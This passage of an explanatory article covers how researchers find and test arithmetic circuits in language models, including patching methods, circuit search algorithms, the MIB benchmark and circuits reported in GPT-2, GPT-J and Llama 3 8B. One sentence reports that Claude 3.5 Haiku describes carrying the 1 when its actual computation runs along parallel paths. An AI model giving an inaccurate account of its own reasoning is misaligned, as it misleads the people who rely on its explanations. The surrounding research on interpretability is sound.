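# Arithmetic circuits in language models and what makes a circuit a faithful account

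## What a circuit is and how a language model answers a sum

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how such a network arrives at its scores by examining and altering its internal parts. In this field, a circuit is a subset of those parts, usually a small one, that researchers propose carries out one task. Simple arithmetic has become a standard task for this work, and since 2023 several groups have reported arithmetic circuits in general-purpose language models, though how strong the evidence is depends on the experiments in each case.

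### From the prompt to the answer

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues followed the prompt "226 - 68 =" through Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of identically structured layers. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) of 14,336 neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and about 459,000 neurons.

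A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. Here there are four: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers called an embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components.

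Each of the four positions has its own stream, and only the attention heads move information between streams. A head's attention pattern determines which earlier positions it copies from, and a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies and how it writes this into the current stream. Without heads, the stream at the equals sign would contain no information about 226 or 68. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found three heads that copy information to the last position for all four basic operations. One in layer 16 copies from the first number, one in layer 2 from the operator, and one in layer 15 from the second number.

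An MLP works at one position at a time. In the standard picture, which Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, set out before their own experiments, each neuron *i* has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. For an input *x* from the residual stream,

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i H_i\,v_i, \qquad H_i=\sigma(x\cdot k_i),$$

where σ is a nonlinear function. The activation $H_i$ is large when the input matches the key, and it determines how much of the value vector goes into the stream. (Llama 3 uses a variant in which two such matches, multiplied together, set the activation.) One neuron in layer 24, for instance, activates strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. On "226 - 68 =" it gives 158 a small push, along with its neighbours.

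After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the equals sign into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. The model has the sum right if 158 has the highest logit. The other three streams affect the answer only through what the heads have copied from them.

To find where 158 first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the stream at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 onward. The architecture would also allow the model to subtract at the position of 68, which comes after both 226 and the minus sign, and copy the result to the last position. A successful probe shows that information is present in the stream, but not whether any later component uses it.

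### Numbers as tokens

The example is simple partly because Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Naganna and colleagues chose models from that family for this reason. GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models used in the same line of research, have such tokens up to about 520.

Other models split numbers into tokens differently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) reports that GPT-3's vocabulary came from a compression procedure that merges frequent strings, so 710 might have its own token while 711 did not. Later, PaLM, Mistral and the first two Llama generations used one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut numbers into chunks of up to three digits from the left. Both methods are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the single-digit models, and newer Llama versions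 and OpenAI's open models among the three-digit ones. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts the number 100 as one token in Llama 3 and three in Gemma and Qwen.

A model that tokenizes numbers one digit at a time needs three predictions to produce 158. It predicts the 1 first, and to get it right it must already have computed whether the subtraction borrows from the hundreds. Each digit may also have its own circuit, since *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports distinct circuits for different digit positions. When the answer is one token, the model produces all of it from one residual stream in one step, and a researcher can score an experiment by measuring a single logit.

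Using only prompts with single-token answers narrows the findings. Nikankin and colleagues used operands from 0 to 300 and dropped every prompt whose result was negative or exceeded the single-token limit. They warn that the same analysis might give different results in models that split numbers into digits. Singh and Strouse's experiments on the GPT-3.5 of early 2023 lend some support to this warning. When adding seven- to nine-digit numbers, the model scored 75.6% with plain numerals and 97.8% on the same additions with commas separating the thousands. Without commas, the tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, so the tokens of the two addends and the answer may not line up by place value. Adding commas aligns them. Extra separators that left the tokens misaligned did not improve accuracy.

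### The model as a graph

To describe parts of a model, researchers represent it as a graph. The nodes are the model's components, which can be attention heads, MLPs or, at a finer grain, single neurons. An edge runs from one component to a later one that receives its output. Because all components share the residual stream, each one's output reaches every later component, which makes the graph very dense. In Llama 3 8B, more than half a million edges connect the 1,056 heads and MLPs.

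*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) defines the model as a graph $G=(N,E)$ with nodes $N$ and edges $E$, and a circuit as a subgraph $C=(N_C,E_C)$ with $N_C\subseteq N$ and $E_C\subseteq E$. Any subgraph fits this definition. The paper considers a circuit a faithful explanation of a task if the model's behaviour on the task stays the same when one ablates everything else, replacing the outputs of all other parts with zeros, averages or some other value without the task's information.

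Rai and colleagues add that a task is, in practice, a dataset. "The subtraction circuit of Llama 3 8B" is shorthand for the parts that account for the model's behaviour on a sample of short prompts, in one format, with small operands, that the model already answers correctly. The size of a circuit also depends on the level at which researchers search for it. At the level of heads, Nikankin and colleagues' subtraction circuit has only 6 of the 1,024 heads, but it keeps all the MLPs, which hold roughly 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters. Finding a small circuit requires a search at the level of neurons.

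### From vision models to a testable claim

The idea of a circuit began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that its basic units are features, such as a detector for curves at a certain angle, and that the weights between features form circuits from which a person can read meaningful algorithms. They also proposed that similar features and circuits recur across models. They called all three claims speculative, but they had a good deal of evidence for the curve detectors. Images optimised to excite the neurons showed curves, and rotating a curve excited the neighbouring detectors in turn. When the researchers set the weights by hand based on their understanding, the result behaved much like the original.

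Elhage and colleagues brought the approach to language models the following year, with the description of the residual stream and heads given above. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers and left out the MLPs because they had had much less success understanding them. This is a serious gap for arithmetic, since the MLPs appear to do most of the calculating.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) then made the notion testable in a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with Mary, the name that occurs only once. The prompts come from 15 templates filled with random one-token names, and the score is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.

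They proposed a circuit of 26 heads. They defined running it alone as running the whole model with the output of every other head replaced by its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which made the proposal testable. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the full performance. They also proposed an algorithm in which some heads detect that a name is a repeat, others keep the later heads from copying the repeated name, and the last group copies the name that remains.

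Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit the most studied circuit in any language model, and many tests of circuit methods still start with it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a recent example, uses IOI partly because the right answer is a single token and success is easy to score.

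### What a circuit paper may claim

Wang and colleagues' paper in fact makes three claims, and papers on arithmetic do not always make all of them.

The most modest claim about a circuit is that certain parts matter. Researchers test this by intervening on a part and checking whether the answer changes. They usually use activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. If a researcher runs "226 - 68 =" but gives one head the output it had on "21 + 17 =", and the probability of 158 drops, then the head matters for that prompt. A stronger claim is that the parts are necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears when the whole set is ablated. But a part can be necessary without being specific to the task. The first MLP in GPT-2 small was the only one whose removal on its own spoiled the IOI task, and a layer so close to the input probably serves almost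 every task. A good test of necessity therefore also checks that the same ablation leaves unrelated abilities intact.

A second claim is that the parts suffice. To test this, researchers keep the proposed circuit, ablate the rest, and measure how closely the result matches the full model's behavior. That closeness is the circuit's faithfulness. Naganna and colleagues ran both a knockout and a "keep-only" test on one set of neurons. Sufficiency is always relative to whatever the experimenter leaves running. Their keep-only test left all the attention heads and all the layers before layer 16 intact, so they claim sufficiency only within the late MLPs. Wang and colleagues left every MLP in GPT-2 small intact. A sufficient circuit may also not be necessary, because a model may have spare parts that take over when the usual ones are removed. Wang and colleagues found some, so they added tests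 of completeness (nothing is missing) and minimality (nothing is superfluous).

The most ambitious claim about a circuit is that its parts carry out a stated algorithm. A circuit that returns 158 for 226 − 68 with everything else ablated might be doing column subtraction, using a memorised table or adding up many rough rules, and a faithfulness score does not distinguish between these. An algorithm specifies intermediate steps, which researchers can test. Column subtraction here requires a borrow in the units column, because 6 is less than 8. If a component carries that borrow, switching it off while leaving the rest of the calculation alone should change the answer to 168. Any other result, or the absence of such a component, is evidence against column subtraction.

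An algorithm should also predict behaviour on inputs outside the original dataset. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) works by spotting the repeated name, so they built passages in which both names repeat. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of these passages, against 0.7% of ordinary prompts. The rate was 0.4% in a control that instead added another mention of the name that was already repeated. They concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

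Stolfo and colleagues in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues in 2024, identified components responsible for sums and the flow of information between them, but did not explain what the components compute. Nikankin and colleagues started from this gap. Miller and colleagues ask more generally for circuit papers to be clearer about which claim they are making.

In AI research, faithfulness can also mean that the reasoning a model writes out matches what it computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Yet when asked for its method, the model describes carrying the 1.

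### Why arithmetic

A sum has exactly one right answer, so it is easy to check whether the model or a circuit got it. The inputs are also easy to list. Operands from 0 to 300 give 90,601 prompts per operation, few enough to run them all and map how a neuron responds to each pair of numbers. With larger numbers, there are soon too many prompts to run. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) counts ten billion five-digit additions, but points out that researchers can still identify the hard cases in advance, such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every digit.

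Addition has known algorithms that we can compare the network with. One is column arithmetic, and another was found in small networks trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) reports that Nanda and colleagues found such a network performing the addition as a rotation around a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three mid-sized language models do something similar with ordinary addition. All these methods give the same answer when they work properly, so correct answers alone can't show which one a model uses. The evidence has to come from the model's mistakes and from interventions on its intermediate steps.

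## How the components that matter are found

Most methods for finding an arithmetic circuit are based on altering one part of the network and seeing how the answer changes. They differ in which parts they test (heads, neurons or edges) and in whether they run each test or only estimate its result.

### Activation patching

To find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for "226 - 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. They first run it on a counterfactual prompt, "21 + 17 =", and store the output of every component. Then they run it normally on "226 - 68 =" and record the probabilities of 158, the correct answer, and 38, the counterfactual's answer. In the third run, they repeat "226 - 68 =" but replace the output of one component, at one position, with its stored output from the first run.

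Let *r* be the original answer, 158, and *r'* the counterfactual one, 38. Write *p* and *p'* for the probabilities of *r* and *r'* in the normal run, and *q* and *q'* for their probabilities in the patched run. The effect of the component is the average of two relative changes:

$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q'-p'}{p'}+\frac{p-q}{q}\right).$$

Suppose the model gives 158 a probability of 0.80 and 38 a probability of 0.001, and patching one head changes these to 0.50 and 0.002. The first fraction is (0.002 − 0.001)/0.001 = 1, the second is (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.6, and *E* is 0.8. A head scores 0 if patching it changes neither probability. The researchers average *E* over many prompts and rank the components by it.

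Both fractions measure relative change, so *E* can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of 38 rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 and that of 158 falls from 0.80 to 0.799, the first fraction is 99 and *E* is about 50. A few such prompts can dominate an average. Many researchers therefore use the logit difference, the logit of 158 minus the logit of 38, which here falls only from 11.3 to 6.7.

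Patching takes one run per component, position and prompt. With 1,056 heads and MLPs and four positions, each prompt takes 4,224 runs. Nikankin and colleagues used 100 prompts per operation, or about 420,000 runs. This is feasible with such short prompts, but patching all 459,000 neurons at a single position would take 46 million runs.

Patching also works in the opposite direction. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) starts from the counterfactual run and inserts one output from the original run, to see whether the original answer comes back. The two directions can give different results. If two heads both copy 226 to the last position and either is sufficient, overwriting one changes little, but restoring one may be enough to bring 226 back. If the answer depends on both 226 and 68, overwriting either loses the original answer, but restoring only one isn't enough to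 recover it. A ranking from one direction can therefore miss components that the other would place near the top.

### Patching a single connection

Overwriting a head's output changes the input of every later component, so the result doesn't show which of them passed the change on. Path patching limits the change to chosen connections between components. For example, a researcher can test whether the MLP in layer 24 uses the output of the layer 16 head that copies 226 to the last position. The researcher gives the MLP the head's output from "21 + 17 =", while every other component still receives the head's output from "226 - 68 =". If the answer changes, the change came through this connection.

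Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give a formula that covers any choice of edges. The input to a component *v* is

$$\sum_{u} \left[\,i_{uv}\,z_u+(1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\,\right],$$

where the sum runs over all earlier components *u*. Here $z_u$ is the output of *u* in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an intact edge and 0 for a patched one. To test one edge, the researcher sets a single *i* to 0. To test a finished circuit, they set it to 0 for every edge outside the circuit.

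Llama 3 8B has more than half a million edges, so testing each one takes more than half a million runs per prompt. Path patching is therefore more practical for checking a few suspected edges than for a full search. Each edge is also only part of a path, and many paths from the input to the output share it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method, Isolating Path Effects, that removes or replaces the contribution of one complete path at a time.

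### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching avoids most of these runs. It uses the gradient, which is the slope of a score *m*, such as the logit difference, with respect to a component's activation. If the activation is *a* on the original prompt and *a'* on the counterfactual, then to a first approximation

$$m(a')-m(a)\approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) extends this to edges, scoring each one by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the slope of *m* with respect to the receiver's input. *The Validation Gap* (2025) applies EAP to arithmetic and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. It reports that EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

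Attribution patching gives a poor estimate when the slope at the original activation is very different from the average slope between the original and counterfactual activations. Suppose a component's activation is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the logit difference rises one for one with the activation up to 2 and is flat after that. Patching the component would lower the logit difference by 2, but attribution patching gives it a score of zero because the slope at 4 is zero. This can easily happen when the model is very sure of its answer.

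Hanna and colleagues' remedy is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It measures the slope at several points between the two prompts and averages:

$$\text{score}(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial L\left(z'+\frac{k}{n}(z-z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

$L$ is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference, $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, and $z_v$ is the receiver's input. The model processes blends of the two prompts' embeddings, such as a vector that is 40% "226" and 60% "21". Both prompts must therefore have the same number of tokens, as "226 - 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" do. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. In the flat-slope example, if the activation moves in proportion to the blend, its values at the five steps are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, and the slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average slope is 0.4,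 so the estimated effect is a drop of 1.6, much closer to the true drop of 2.

A variant blends the activations themselves, one layer at a time. This multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers, from about 5 to about 160 in Llama 3 8B.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six language tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, but circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than either. Even exact scores have a weakness. They measure each edge with the rest of the model intact, but in a circuit thousands of other edges are missing too.

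### Searching for the whole circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this into account by deleting edges one after another. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the full graph *G* and works from the output back to the input. At each component it tries every incoming edge, feeding in the counterfactual activation instead of the real one. It then measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If *H* is the graph so far and $H_{new}$ the graph without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

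$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{new})-D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

With a threshold τ of 0.01 and a current divergence of 0.20, an edge is removed if removing it raises the divergence to 0.205, since the increase is smaller than τ, but kept if removing it raises the divergence to 0.25.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task that resembles arithmetic, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was less dependable on other tasks. It tended to miss components that make the right answer less likely, and in one case the order in which it tried the edges affected the outcome. Order would matter if two edges supplied the same information, because ACDC could delete whichever it tried first and would then have to keep the other.

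ACDC needs at least one run of the whole dataset per edge. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) report that ACDC took 5.2 hours on one high-end GPU with 200 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in GPT-2 small. Their own method, edge pruning, took 46 minutes, and EAP took 21 seconds. When each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, the remaining circuit's divergence from the full model was 0.92 for ACDC, 3.47 for EAP and 0.25 for edge pruning.

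Edge pruning turns the search into a training problem. Each edge from *j* to *i* gets a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and component *i* receives

$$\sum_{j}\left[\,z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\,\right],$$

a blend of the real outputs $y_j$ and the counterfactual outputs $\tilde{y}_j$. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the masks, to minimise the KL divergence plus a penalty $\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$, where *s* is the share of edges removed and *t* the target. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns each mask into a yes or a no. Because training changes all the masks together, it can take account of how edges depend on each other. It also copes well with large datasets: on 100,000 prompts it took 51 minutes, against 3.4 hours for EAP. The price is memory, since the method has to store each earlier output separately instead of adding them up. For a model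 with 13 billion parameters, Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 GPUs.

Training masks to reproduce the model's output risks finding a subgraph that gives the right output in a way the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this with "reset" networks, controls that had lost the trained ability. An older mask-training method still made some progress on these networks. The researchers took this as a sign that the method is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Bhaskar and colleagues concede that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

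### The counterfactual decides what turns up

All these methods, as described here, compare activations on two prompts. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by *a'* − *a*, so a component with the same output on both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Exact patching gives the same result, since it replaces the output with an identical one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

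The counterfactual "21 + 17 =" differs from "226 - 68 =" in both the numbers and the operation, so comparing the two can reveal most of what is specific to the prompt, including the head in layer 2 that copies the operator. If the counterfactual were "21 - 17 =", this head would copy the same minus sign in both prompts and probably wouldn't be found. The remaining components would be those that carry the operands or depend on them.

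de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, do the reverse. They keep the numbers and flip the sign, from "44 + 22 =" to "44 - 22 =". Components that only recognise or transport 44 and 22 now cancel out, and the search finds those whose output depends on whether the model is adding or subtracting. Anything that does the same work in both operations cancels out too.

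One could instead remove the operation and compare "42 + 34 =" with "42 nothing 34 =". The operands still cancel out, but components that addition and subtraction share can now appear, because the second prompt asks for no calculation. But the second prompt has no correct answer to serve as *r'*, so *E* is undefined and the researcher has to measure only how far the score for 76 falls. Some components may also appear only because they react to an odd word.

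A counterfactual that changes a single digit can also change the carry. For the prompt "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", MIB offers seven counterfactuals, which replace both operands, a single digit or the carry. The one that changes the last digit of the first number is "The sum of 24 and 64 is:". Because 7 + 4 produces a carry and 4 + 4 does not, comparing these two prompts identifies components that track the carry as well as those that track the digit. Replacing 27 with 26 would change the digit and keep the carry.

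Conmy and colleagues found that all the search methods they tested were very sensitive to the choice of replacement activations. Their clearest case comes from two toy transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs, so the true circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from counterfactual prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

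### Which answer and which prompts

The score also has to be computed for a particular answer. Nikankin and colleagues use the correct one, which works because they keep only prompts that the model gets right. De Varda and colleagues could not do this because they wanted to compare circuits for "44 + 22 =" with circuits for the same sum in English, Spanish and Italian words, and the median accuracy of their 13 models fell from 87.4% with numerals to 36.4% in English and 6.8% in Italian. If a model answers 68 to "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", scoring by the logit of 66 identifies the components that would have produced the right answer, which are not necessarily the ones that produced 68.

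They therefore record the model's own answers to each prompt and its sign-flipped version, and look for the units that make it give one answer rather than the other. This also works when the model's answers are wrong. But if the model gives the same answer to both versions, there is no difference to explain, so they drop the pair. The analysis therefore leaves out the cases in which a model ignores the sign altogether.

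Keeping only correct prompts is a much stronger filter. Nikankin and colleagues do this to reduce noise and to make sure that the circuit contains only components responsible for correct answers. But a component that matters mainly when the model answers incorrectly is then unlikely to be in the circuit. How much the filter removes depends on the model. On MIB's arithmetic problems, with operands of up to two digits, Llama 3.1 8B gets 96% of additions right, and the much smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets 37%. The smaller model's addition circuit would be a circuit for only that 37%, which are probably the easier additions.

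Some evidence suggests that it matters whether the models can solve the problems used to locate a circuit. De Varda and colleagues found that circuits located on numeric problems the models mostly solved predicted which problems they would solve in words, while circuits located on numeric problems they could not solve did not.

Finally, the usual procedure averages the scores over all prompts and returns one circuit, even if the model processes some prompts differently from others. Rai and colleagues mixed additions with an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit. Its faithfulness on addition was 0.92, the same as for a circuit found on additions alone, so the score did not reveal that the tasks had been mixed.

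### How the methods compare on arithmetic

MIB is the main attempt to compare search methods on equal terms. Its arithmetic task has about 75,000 additions and subtractions in six templates, four in words, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", and two in symbols. Mueller and colleagues report circuit scores on this task only for Llama 3.1 8B, because Gemma and Qwen tokenize numbers digit by digit and GPT-2 small can hardly do the arithmetic.

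Each method must produce circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. Mueller and colleagues measure each circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 1 means the same logit difference as the full model and 0 means no better than ablating everything. They then plot faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better, and the area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best.

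| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| EAP with counterfactual activations | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.99 | 0.00 |

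EAP-IG is clearly the best of these on CPR. Plain EAP comes within 0.01 of it on CMD but is far behind on CPR, because the two columns use different circuits. Mueller and colleagues select the edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD and those with the highest positive scores for CPR. EAP's ranking thus works well as long as the circuit may include edges that count against the right answer. Counterfactual activations also have an advantage over averages, because the benchmark itself ablates with counterfactuals.

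The near-perfect distances are weak evidence about small circuits. CMD weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with more than half of the edges get half the weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% would still have a CMD of about 0.01. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1% is more than 5,000 edges, so the score is almost no evidence of whether a circuit small enough to understand would work.

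MIB's baselines also mostly use a counterfactual prompt with random operands, such as "The sum of 42 and 29 is:", which leaves the operation unchanged. A component that only detects that the task is addition has about the same output on the original and counterfactual prompts, so a circuit can omit it and still get a perfect score.

Several methods have no arithmetic score. Mueller and colleagues left out anything that took more than a week, which excluded exact edge patching on Llama, and the mask-training method they tested did not fit in an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory. ACDC is not among their baselines. The arithmetic column therefore compares the less compute-intensive approximations with each other, but not with the exact scores they approximate.

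Arad and colleagues report on a competition later in 2025 that added eight methods. Only one has an arithmetic result on both measures, with a CPR of 1.04 and a CMD of 0.01. A CPR above 1 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits preferred the right answer more strongly than the full model does. For this method, Nikankin and co-authors kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how edges are chosen from them. They recalculated the scores on resampled sets of prompts, discarded edges whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges. The competition's best entries on CPR overall combine the scores of several methods and have no arithmetic result. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses MIB's arithmetic data, to test a gradient method that accounts for interactions between components.

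## The arithmetic circuits reported in language models

### From the operands to the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, appear to have been the first to study the internal computations of general-purpose language models doing arithmetic. Their main model was GPT-J, with 28 layers and six billion parameters. They gave it questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", preceded by two solved examples, and patched whole attention layers and MLPs at every position. Patching the first MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last position, the large effects came from patching the attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20.

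Changing the numbers usually changes the answer too, so these effects don't show which components carry the numbers and which carry the answer. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries only the answer should have almost no effect there. The attention layers kept much the same pattern of effects, but the late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. In Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, that share fell from 34–43% to 6–8%.

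Part of this fall comes from the measure, which is the effect score *E* that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. The score has one term for the rise in one answer's probability and another for the fall in the other's, and the two largely cancel when both answers are the same number. If patching lowers the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.40, this drop in probability adds 0.125 to the score when the answers differ, but the whole score is 0.025 when they are the same. Weak effects shrink more than strong ones, so the shares change as well. The change in location is better evidence. Layers 19 and 20 had the largest effects when the answers differed, and layers 14 to 18 had the largest when they were the same. Stolfo and colleagues report that a measure based on log probabilities leads to the same conclusions.

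The late MLPs matter much less for other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to find a number in the prompt ("Paul has 3 apples and 5 pens. How many pens does Paul have?") and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. These results show that certain layers matter, but Stolfo and colleagues did not separate the attention heads or test whether the layers they found can produce the answers with the rest of the model ablated.

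### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) ran that test on a simpler operation. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. They scored the model by subtracting the total probability of invalid years from the total probability of valid ones, and it averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. For the counterfactual, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any continuation valid.

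They used path patching to work back from the output and found four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11, and seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that feed them. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate vector, to see which tokens each part favours. The heads attend to the start year and favour that year itself. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 favour all later years, and the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mostly through the other three. No single neuron in layer 10 separates valid from invalid years, but the ten most important ones together roughly do.

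With real input to the circuit and counterfactual input everywhere else, the score was 72.7%, which Hanna and colleagues give as 89.5% of the original. When they swapped the inputs, it fell to −36.6%. A negative score makes sense if the circuit sets the cut-off, because a circuit that receives 1701 will favour many years before 1732. The sufficiency result covers only the upper part of the network, because the heads still received normal input from everything below them.

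The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a price range. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising list of years until Hanna and colleagues added another MLP and two heads. GPT-2 small also uses the same circuit on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where it wrongly predicts a year after 1732.

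Comparison does not always depend on late MLPs. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six newer models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". In Qwen2.5 3B, two heads in layer 24 write a signal that separates yes from no, which is absent from the residual stream just before them. Other Qwen models have similar heads, but in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B the information appears earlier and is spread over more components. The contrast with GPT-2 may come from the task as well as the models, since these questions, unlike the GPT-2 one, have two full numbers and a yes-or-no answer.

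### The circuit in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues still provide the most detailed map for the four basic operations. They found the circuit in Llama 3 8B by activation patching, then tested it on another 100 prompts per operation. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they did not put solved examples before the question, so that the circuit would not include components that only process examples.

With all the MLPs kept, six heads gave a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 0.90. All four circuits share the three heads that fetch the numbers and the operator, but their other heads vary. For example, subtraction uses two heads in layer 13 that addition does not. Combining the four circuits gives one with 22 different heads and an average faithfulness of 0.96.

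An experiment by Nikankin and colleagues suggests that the model does not start to subtract before the equals sign. They cut off all earlier attention into the position that each of the three shared heads copies from, and performance did not change. If the model had done part of "226 - 68" at the position of 68, performance should have dropped. The head that copies from 68 therefore seems to carry information about 68 alone. That information includes numerical features that the first MLP has added to the token's embedding. One neuron in that MLP responds to numbers near 17 or 170, and another to numbers that end in 8.

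The late MLPs then appear to build the answer. Linear probes can recover it only from layer 16 on, and Nikankin and colleagues argue that the MLPs must write it because the circuit has no other components there. This argument is strongest for addition and subtraction, whose last attention head is in layer 16. The multiplication circuit has five heads after layer 16 and the division circuit has one, so attention may also contribute to those answers.

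These circuits keep every MLP, so even with no heads they would hold five-sixths of the model's parameters. Most of the reduction comes from keeping fewer neurons. About 200 per layer are enough in the upper 16 layers, and most of these are tuned to simple numerical patterns. But that test kept nearly all of the MLPs in the lower half of the network, about 2.8 billion parameters. The scores are therefore good evidence that few heads need to move information to the last position, but much weaker evidence that the arithmetic takes place in a small part of the model.

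### When the numbers reach the last position

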